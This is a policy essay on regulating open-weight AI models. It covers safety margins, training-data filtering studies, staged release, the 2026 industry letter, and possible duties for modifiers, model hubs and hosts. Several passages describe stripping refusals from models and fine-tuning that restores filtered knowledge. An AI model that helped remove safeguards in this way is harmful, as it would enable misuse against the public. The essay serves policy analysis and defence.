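A developer can allow for later modification by leaving a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a "buffer". If a model would be too dangerous to release with a score of 60 on some test, and the developer expects modifiers to add up to 15 points, the developer would treat 45 as the limit. Google DeepMind already includes buffers in its capability assessments. This duty suits both closed and open models because the developer applies the margin before release. An open-weight model needs a wider margin because people can go on improving it for years.

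Choosing the size of the margin, here 15 points, is difficult. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, extra hacking practice barely raised the model's scores, so a narrow margin would have seemed sufficient. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2, by contrast, seems to have made it far better at building exploits. A margin based on the gpt-oss result would probably have been much too narrow for GLM-5.2. But if regulators required a margin wide enough for the worst case, they would also hold back models that nobody would have made dangerous.

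Licence terms can prohibit particular changes, such as fine-tuning that weakens safeguards. They can also state how far a customer may change the model before the developer's safety assessment stops applying. Williams and colleagues include a duty to enforce these terms, which is realistic for a closed model because the developer can cut off access. With open weights, the developer would have to find the offender and take legal action, possibly in another country. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which were allegedly put to military use in China although the licence prohibited it. A licence may still restrain banks and hospitals, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect.

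Publishing a model's weights weakens a duty to provide information less than it weakens the developer's other possible duties. The developer can still tell modifiers what the model can do, what its limits are and which changes are likely to weaken its safeguards. EU law already requires some of this. Williams and colleagues also suggest that developers use clear version numbers and recommend tests for modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a model into a school tutor could then repeat the refusal tests and discover the kind of accidental loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues found. Information will not deter someone who wants to remove the refusals, and a detailed list of dangerous changes might help them.

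### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to make the model harder to misuse by keeping hazardous material out of its training data. If this works, someone who removes the model's refusals gains less, because the model never learned that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the data, while for the others they removed documents that seemed likely to teach biology relevant to weapons.

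Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed. A small language model examined the rest and decided which to remove. Because the slower second stage had so little to read, it used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used the second stage for the last part of training, which reduced the share removed there from about 9% to 5%.

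To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge an attacker would want. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never showed the model all the options together. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

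The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those safeguards. People who modify a model for legitimate purposes would therefore be less likely to destroy this protection by accident than to weaken trained refusals.

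O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a large amount in absolute terms. They suspect that good training data would be harder for an attacker to obtain, since WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to chat.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, though a person could also find them without the agent.

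Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for general behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with anything, without reading particular documents. If they are right, requiring developers to filter training data could make a stripped model less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but would do little about Kumma's sexual conversations or a chatbot that praises terrorists.

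### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Two newer studies suggest that filtering, or an addition to it, becomes more effective as models grow. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. They compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

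Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also trained models against the removed material, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the data with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured the effect by how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

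With about a billion parameters, a model that had only been filtered needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with the added training needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. With 113 million parameters, the added training only tripled the number. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the larger model's original training. The result also depends on the measure. On medical questions, after enough fine-tuning of both, the model with the added training ended up level with one whose developers had filtered out individual medical words.

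Current defences can still fail. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning with modest resources and relevant data restored the ability that filtering had removed.

A legal duty to filter training data would raise further problems. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, some frontier developers had said that they filtered their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how well it worked. A regulator could demand those details, or test whether the finished model lacks the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove and how easily someone can restore it. The duty would come too late for models that developers have already trained, because filtering requires training a new model.

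Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, even simple filtering made the models worse at biology, the neighbouring subject they were supposed to keep. The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. According to its experiments, the developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently. A company that publishes weights could similarly release the filtered version and keep the full one on its own servers.

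*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects that whoever controls the same filters can use them to suppress any information they dislike. Someone who alters a public data set could also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. The concern is realistic because China already expects models to refuse many political questions, and a model that has never read about an event can't describe it even if someone removes its refusals. A law could reduce the risk by limiting the duty to a short, public list of subjects, but a government that wanted to censor models could still build its own filters.

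### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. They describe four levels of access and consider open download still appropriate for most models.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can download, run and alter the weights | Nobody can recall the copies |
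| Verified download | Approved researchers can download the weights if they meet security standards | A single leak could make the model public |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model without obtaining its weights | Some research is impossible, and someone must pay to run the service |
| No release | Outsiders get no access | The public loses the benefits, and another developer may publish a similar model |

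Verified download is for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science. Özcan and colleagues compare it to the UK Biobank, which gives vetted researchers access to sensitive medical data. The comparison is useful for the vetting, but weights become harder to protect as more people hold them. If 200 researchers each had an independent 1 in 200 chance of leaking the model, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sandbox avoids this risk because the weights stay with the developer or another host.

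Staging can also mean delaying the release of the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Those delays gave evaluators and defenders some time, but the companies themselves decided when to release the weights. Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, a model would move to a more open level only if the evidence showed this was safe.

There is no agreement yet on what evidence would be enough. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with CBRN weapons. DeepSeek published, with few constraints, the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. But if one company withholds a model as too risky and a competitor publishes one of similar ability, the first company's caution achieves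 little. Özcan and colleagues want the government AI institutes to develop common thresholds and tests. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of release.

### The July 2026 letter

Advocates of open models object that restrictions like these would do more harm than good. Their case became prominent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration, arguing that losing access to foreign models would weaken start-ups and help the largest AI companies form a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia,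 Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website. It had about 25 signatories at first, 77 soon afterwards according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

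The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They add that if a country relies on a few closed models, a breach or fault in one could affect many users.

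These are strong arguments against a general ban on open weights, but weaker against most of the duties discussed here. A developer can publish better information, leave a safety margin or filter a narrow category of biology out of its training data and still release its model. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

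The main disagreement is over when to act. The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", while a safety margin or a tiered release restricts a model before anyone has misused it. Documented harm from modified models is still scarce, which supports the signatories' position. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of catastrophes so far is not evidence of safety when capabilities are improving quickly, and that waiting for clear proof could be a serious mistake. Their reply is most convincing for the few kinds of misuse that could kill very large numbers of people, since a government could not undo the release after the first attack.

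Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a post the company published. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or terrorists. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and supports exempting less capable ones. He also points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer.

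Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He thinks biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in is good evidence for the signatories' view in cybersecurity, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in biology. Because the balance may differ between the two fields, there is reason to set separate thresholds for each kind of risk.

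Both sides have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Anthropic would benefit from having fewer free competitors. Many of the signatories sell the chips and hosting that people need to run open models. An exemption for less capable models would spare most start-ups the cost of testing, but it would not help those that build on the strongest open models if developers stopped publishing them.

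The signatories also warn that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Many of the best open-weight models already come from China, so if a duty applied only to American developers, Americans could still download equally capable models that had not met it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

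## What could be required of modifiers, hosts and app makers?

Rules for the original developer have little effect once other people have copies of the weights. Governments could instead regulate the people who modify models, the companies that distribute and run them, and the makers of apps built on them.

### Possible duties for modifiers

Williams and colleagues list six kinds of duty for modifiers: registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the changed model, replacing weakened safeguards, reporting incidents, and keeping internal policies on matters such as copyright. A law could also prohibit certain changes, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons.

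The burden would depend heavily on who has these duties. For example, three hypothetical modifiers start with the same frontier open-weight model. A software firm with 60 employees fine-tunes it on clinical notes so hospitals can use it to summarise patient records. A hobbyist removes its refusals and publishes the result on a model hub. A large technology company retrains it with half as much compute as the original developer used.

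The hospital firm could probably meet most of the duties. It would only have to add a description of its own changes to the original developer's documentation. Testing could also be limited if the developer had produced a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The firm would then have to show that its copy stayed within the limits of that argument. If fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the refusals, the firm could train them back in or put a filter in front of the model.

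The hobbyist could register the change and describe it in a sentence, but replacing the removed refusals would undo the modification. A filter would not help, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A strict duty to replace safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing for this hobbyist.

The retraining company is in a similar position to an original developer and could afford similar tests, but it may not know what data the original developer used. The hospital firm knows even less. Williams and colleagues therefore note that duties on modifiers may work only if the law also requires original developers to share the relevant documents.

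Aviation regulators in the US and the EU require a company to get a supplemental type certificate before modifying a certified aircraft. The certificate covers the effect of the change on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Regulators require less for minor changes, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. Similarly graded requirements could work for the hospital firm and the retraining company. They would be much harder to enforce against the hobbyist, who can strip the safeguards from a small model at home in minutes.

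### Whom would each criterion cover?

Williams and colleagues argue that, ideally, a modifier would have duties only if the change was likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulating the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. Regulators need practical criteria for judging this. A good criterion would reliably indicate risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not be too broad. The table applies some of the criteria Williams and colleagues discuss to the three modifiers, using invented thresholds.

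| Criterion | Hospital firm | Hobbyist | Retraining company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 250 employees | No | No | Yes |
| Modification used over 10% of the original training compute | No | No | Yes |
| Modifier controls the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety features changed | Only if accidental changes count | Yes | Depends on the training |
| Training data included material on chemical or biological weapons | Unclear, since medical data may overlap | No | Depends on the data |
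| Marked gain in capability | Possibly, in medicine | No | Probably |
| Original model exceeded a compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original safety case no longer holds | Only if the change affects its argument | Yes, if it relied on refusals | Probably |
| Release for open-ended use | No | Yes | Yes, if the product is general |

Size and compute are easy to measure, and thresholds based on them exempt small firms, but they also exempt the hobbyist, much as the EU's one-third rule does. A company can also stop training just below a compute threshold. Capability gains are a better sign of risk, but nobody can measure them until the modifier has made the change. The original model's training compute is useful for excluding weak models, but on its own it doesn't distinguish the hospital firm from the hobbyist.

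The test of whether the safety case still holds comes closest to the purpose of the rules, but its result depends on how the original developer argued that the model was safe. OpenAI tested gpt-oss without its refusals and after hostile training. A safety case based on those tests might still hold for a copy with the refusals removed, in which case the hobbyist who removed them would have no further duties. If a developer had relied on refusals, the same change would invalidate its safety case. This distinction seems sensible, but the test can't be applied to a model whose developer never produced a safety case.

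Most of these criteria fit app makers poorly. A toy maker that adds instructions and memory to someone else's model uses no training compute and doesn't change the weights. Williams and colleagues mention a rise in the cost of running the model as a possible criterion. That might cover an agent that calls the model hundreds of times per task, but it probably wouldn't cover a talking toy.

Rules for a specific kind of product suit such apps better. A law on AI toys could require the maker to test the finished toy in conversations as long as those children are likely to have, and to tell the model's developer about serious failures. Under such a law, OpenAI might have learned of the problems with Kumma from its maker, FoloToy, before a consumer group reported them.

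### A combined test

Williams and colleagues also sketch a test that combines several criteria. A modifier could have duties only if the original model was already regulated. The duties would then apply to anyone who intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards. As a backstop, they would also apply to modifiers who had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large increase in the model's capability in a high-risk field, or the use of a lot of compute to make the change.

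Modifiers covered by the test would have to register. They would also have to show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment. Someone who removes a model's safeguards could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk without them.

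This test would normally leave out the hospital firm and cover the other two modifiers, which is roughly the right result. But the word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to test their models. The hospital firm would take on duties if it found that the refusals had weakened and released the model anyway, but if it never tested, it could plausibly say it did not know. Regulators could reduce this problem by expecting every firm that modifies a regulated model to run a short, standard refusal test.

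The test also misses a company that turns an unregulated model into a very capable one. Williams and colleagues suggest starting the compute backstop at perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating original models, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP if that threshold were 10²⁵. Cursor probably used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to build Composer 2, but the base model, Kimi K2.5, may have been trained with less than 10²⁵. If so, the base model would be unregulated, and Cursor's extra training would not count under this test. Regulators would still need a rule that treats a company doing this much retraining as a developer in its own right.

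The neo-Nazi who sold a chatbot for $14.88 is another difficult case. Reports differ on whether he stripped the model himself. If he did, the test would cover him, provided the original model was regulated. If he started with a copy already stripped by someone else, there might have been no safeguards left for him to alter, and only the vaguer backstop would apply. A law could cover him more reliably by imposing duties on anyone who knowingly offers a stripped model to the public, whoever stripped it.

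### Model hubs and app stores

A regulator may find it easier to deal with a few large distributors than with thousands of modifiers. Tech Against Terrorism said in July 2026 that it was not arguing for a ban on open models and that "the proportionate intervention is at the distribution and evaluation layers". It also asked governments to track how models stripped of their safeguards circulate.

The National quotes a more specific proposal that the group made in October. Companies that host, serve, list or sell models would keep stripped and other modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and would verify the identity of anyone who wants access to them. CBS News describes a stronger proposal, to ban stripped models from public repositories. A security researcher could still get a stripped model from a hub by proving her identity under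 the first proposal, but would have to go elsewhere under the second.

The wording in The National does not include age checks, though a hub that verifies identity could also use that information to exclude children. Hadley told LBC that he fears "a vulnerable teenager with a Nazi coach on call". An age check on a hub might keep that teenager from downloading a stripped model there, but it would not affect a chatbot that an extremist sells directly.

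Testing does not look prohibitively expensive. Hadley told CBS News that the group can run its benchmark for $500. Testing all 29,000 repositories that advertise uncensored models would cost $14.5 million if that is the price per model, or about $90,000 if it covers the whole run of 162 models. Hubs could reduce the bill by starting with the most downloaded models and skipping duplicates. The group wants governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks.

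Choosing a pass mark would be harder. Most of the 81 models that failed the October benchmark had never been stripped. If hubs applied that benchmark's pass mark only to modified copies, they could hide a medical model for a weakness it inherited while still recommending the original. Comparing each copy with its original would be fairer. The stripped Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 97 to about 3, would clearly fail, and a medical version that scored 95 would pass. But this comparison would miss a copy of a model that had hardly refused anything before it was modified, so hubs would need a standard for originals too.

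Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the recommendations in the benchmark's report are "incompatible with open research". He said they went beyond what groups that include academics and open-source developers generally propose, and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. His objection is strongest against a complete ban, because researchers study stripped models to learn how refusals work and how to make them harder to remove. It is weaker against hiding a model from recommendations, since anyone who knows its name could still find it. Identity checks fall in between, because they would let most researchers continue but would end anonymous access, which some may need.

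Hugging Face says it continually moderates its site and acts on models that break its content policy, but there is evidence that it misses a lot. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model for making sexual images of an actress, who looked like a teenager in them. Hugging Face had hosted the model for almost five months, although its policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or is made without consent. The company removed some of the models in the article after Transformer sent it their addresses.

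Much of the material came from an archive of Civitai, another model-sharing site, which had banned deepfake models of real people. Users had apparently responded to the ban by moving the files to a different site. A rule for only one site would probably have the same result, but a rule for all large model-sharing sites would at least make the files harder to find.

Hugging Face also runs apps for its users on a service called Spaces, where it has more control than it does over a downloaded file. When the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing apps there in June 2026, seven undressed an AI-generated woman on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

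AI Forensics then put up its own app, which collected requests without producing images. Within a week the app received 1,081 submissions. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3% of the apps AI Forensics audited moderated their output. It would be reasonable to expect Hugging Face to do more about such apps than about files it only stores, because it could block the images before users receive them.

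App stores could ask app makers to name the underlying model and supply test results for the finished app. The stores would have to repeat the check, because an app maker can replace the model after approval without changing anything the store can see.

### Inference providers

Tech Against Terrorism also wants inference providers to check customers who run stripped models at scale. Williams and colleagues describe a comparable EU rule for certain chemicals that people can use to make bombs. Suppliers must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. An inference provider could similarly ask who a customer is and why they need a model without refusals. A firm that tests computer security or a police unit that simulates attacks should be able to answer.

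Such a duty would need a definition of "at scale". Counting requests is one option, but a single plotter may need very few. Counting the customer's own users would fit the proposal better, since it would target anyone who builds a public chatbot on a stripped model and could thereby pass harmful help to many other people.

The provider also has to know which model it is running. This is easy when it offers a fixed list of models, but much harder when a customer rents a bare machine and uploads encrypted files. Inspecting those files might also reveal patient records or trade secrets. Regulators could therefore begin with providers that choose and serve models themselves. Gao and colleagues' statistical test would let an auditor check for less than a dollar whether such a provider serves the model it advertises. The test would work poorly on an ordinary app, because the app's hidden instructions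 change the answers even if the model is the right one.

Checks on hosts would make the most difference for the largest models, which few people can run without renting computers. They would not affect a small model that someone has already downloaded. LBC reports that one copy that gave harmful advice could run on a phone. People also share copies privately, without a hub or host. A provider in a country with no such rules could serve a stripped frontier model to customers anywhere. A government could try to block payments or access to a foreign service, but a determined customer might get around both.

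### Liability after harm

Negligence law could apply to some modifiers without a new AI law. It generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Williams and colleagues think a modifier's risks may be easier to foresee than an original developer's, because modifiers often work in one field. For example, the hospital firm should expect that a summary could leave out a drug allergy. If it never checked for such omissions and a patient died because of one, the family would have a plausible case.

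The family would still have to show that the firm had been careless and that the carelessness caused the death. That could be difficult, because the firm and the original developer have most of the evidence. A contract between the two companies might determine which of them ultimately pays. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could help claimants by presuming that a developer was responsible unless the developer proved otherwise.

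Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that existing liability frameworks treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, even though it can change the model's behaviour and risks. Zhang would base responsibility on who could control the change and what new capabilities the modifier should objectively have foreseen. Modifiers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, and would have to disclose risks and keep records. Those records would help the patient's family find out whether the hospital firm had tested for missing allergies, and whether the fault was in the original model.

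Product liability can be easier for an injured person to prove, because in many countries the claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. A court would first have to decide whether the model or app is a product and who made it. The hospital firm is a natural defendant because it sells finished software under its own name. Both questions are harder to answer for altered weights released for free.

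Neither kind of law is likely to do much about the hobbyist. A victim would have to identify an anonymous person, prove that an attacker had used that person's copy of the model, and persuade a court to hold the modifier responsible for somebody else's crime. Even if the victim won, the hobbyist might be unable to pay. The retraining company is easier to find and has more to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence it more.

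Liability also applies only after someone has suffered harm. This avoids burdening firms over risks that never materialise, and courts can deal with accidents that no regulator foresaw. But the prospect of damages is useful only if it changes behaviour beforehand. Courts develop the law slowly, and no payment could make up for an attack that killed thousands of people.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

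Regulating the hospital firm but not the general-purpose model could make the product less safe than having no rule, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Such a rule may seem natural because the firm knows how people will use the product. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for general readers published by Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

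The model has a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, or withdraws.
4. The specialist adds to that safety, or withdraws. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.
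5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product. Let b be the safety level the developer reaches and s the level of the finished product. If the firms split the revenue evenly and the model's other quantities are set to 1, their profits are

developer: s/2 − b²

specialist: s/2 − (s − b)².

Each firm receives half the revenue and pays for its own contribution, and each further increase in a contribution costs more than the last. Without regulation, the specialist does best by contributing 0.25, however much the developer has contributed. The developer also does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

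Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The product was already safer than that, but the requirement causes its safety to fall to 0.49. The developer now knows that if it contributes nothing, the specialist must supply the full 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist complies because it would still make a tiny profit. The developer therefore stops its safety work, saving the whole cost and losing only a little revenue.

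The table uses the same formulas to compare several rules.

| Minimum level | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist only: 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer only: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
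| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. The loss in safety can be much larger than 0.01, since a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. A minimum of 0.60 improves safety but eliminates the specialist's profit.

In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the firms bargain again over how to split the revenue after the regulator announces the 0.49 minimum. Final safety is still 0.49, but the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues also prove that some weak rule will backfire in the simple model whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. In simulations where firms also choose how much to spend on performance, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could also backfire.

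Legal safety minimums for both the developer and the specialist can leave both firms better off by making their promises to spend more on safety credible. Each firm would gain if both spent more, but the specialist chooses its spending after the developer and, without minimums, could save money by breaking its promise. The developer expects this, so it spends less too.

The result is a warning about how firms might respond, and Fast Company Middle East notes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Real developers sell to thousands of customers and have reputations to protect, so OpenAI would be unlikely to abandon safety work because one hospital supplier had a new duty. The proof also assumes that the firms share revenue, which fits a company that pays for access to a closed model better than one that downloads open weights for free. It does not fit hobbyists who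 remove refusals, since they are not trying to sell a safer product. The warning is most relevant where lawmakers set a low standard for apps and assume that model developers will behave as before.

### Small firms and enforcement

Duties on modifiers would be hardest on small firms. If registration and testing cost €30,000 for each modified model, a company with annual sales of €100 million would spend 0.03% of its revenue on each one, while a company with sales of €300,000 would spend 10%. Williams and colleagues fear that some firms would stay out of the market or leave it, which would strengthen the largest companies. They cite an estimate that about half of the start-ups that reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2024 were AI-related. They do not measure how many firms a particular rule would drive out, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

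Some small firms might ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to check. A broad law could also overwhelm the regulator. If 5% of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023 had to submit a safety case, the regulator would receive 900. If each took one person two weeks to review, the work would occupy about 40 people for a year. Williams and colleagues warn that there may not be enough experts to write good safety cases, so requiring them from too many firms could produce documents of little value.

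### The recommended sequence

For these reasons, Williams and colleagues would introduce measures gradually, starting with voluntary government guidance for modifiers and original developers. Governments would advise modifiers to choose well-documented models, avoid changes likely to increase risk, test a model if they suspect a problem, and report incidents. They would advise original developers to tell modifiers which changes are dangerous and how to test for them. Courts might later use the guidance to decide whether a modifier had taken reasonable care, so even voluntary guidance could have some legal force.

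Governments that regulate original developers would require them to consider how others might change their models and to reduce the resulting risks where feasible. Meanwhile, regulators would watch for harm and investigate whether modified models had caused it. If enough harm continued despite the guidance and the rules for developers, governments would add duties for a small group of modifiers, selected by something like the combined test.

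Under this order, original developers would have duties before modifiers did, which avoids the situation in which Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules can backfire. It also spares the hospital firm new rules while nobody knows whether firms like it cause much harm. But investigators rarely establish whether a harmful model had been modified, so harm could accumulate without producing the evidence needed to trigger the next step. Governments could address this early by having investigators record the model and version involved in serious incidents, and by requiring simple registration from anyone who publishes a modified version of a highly capable model. For mass-casualty risks, they could also act on test results rather than wait for someone to use a stripped model in an attack.
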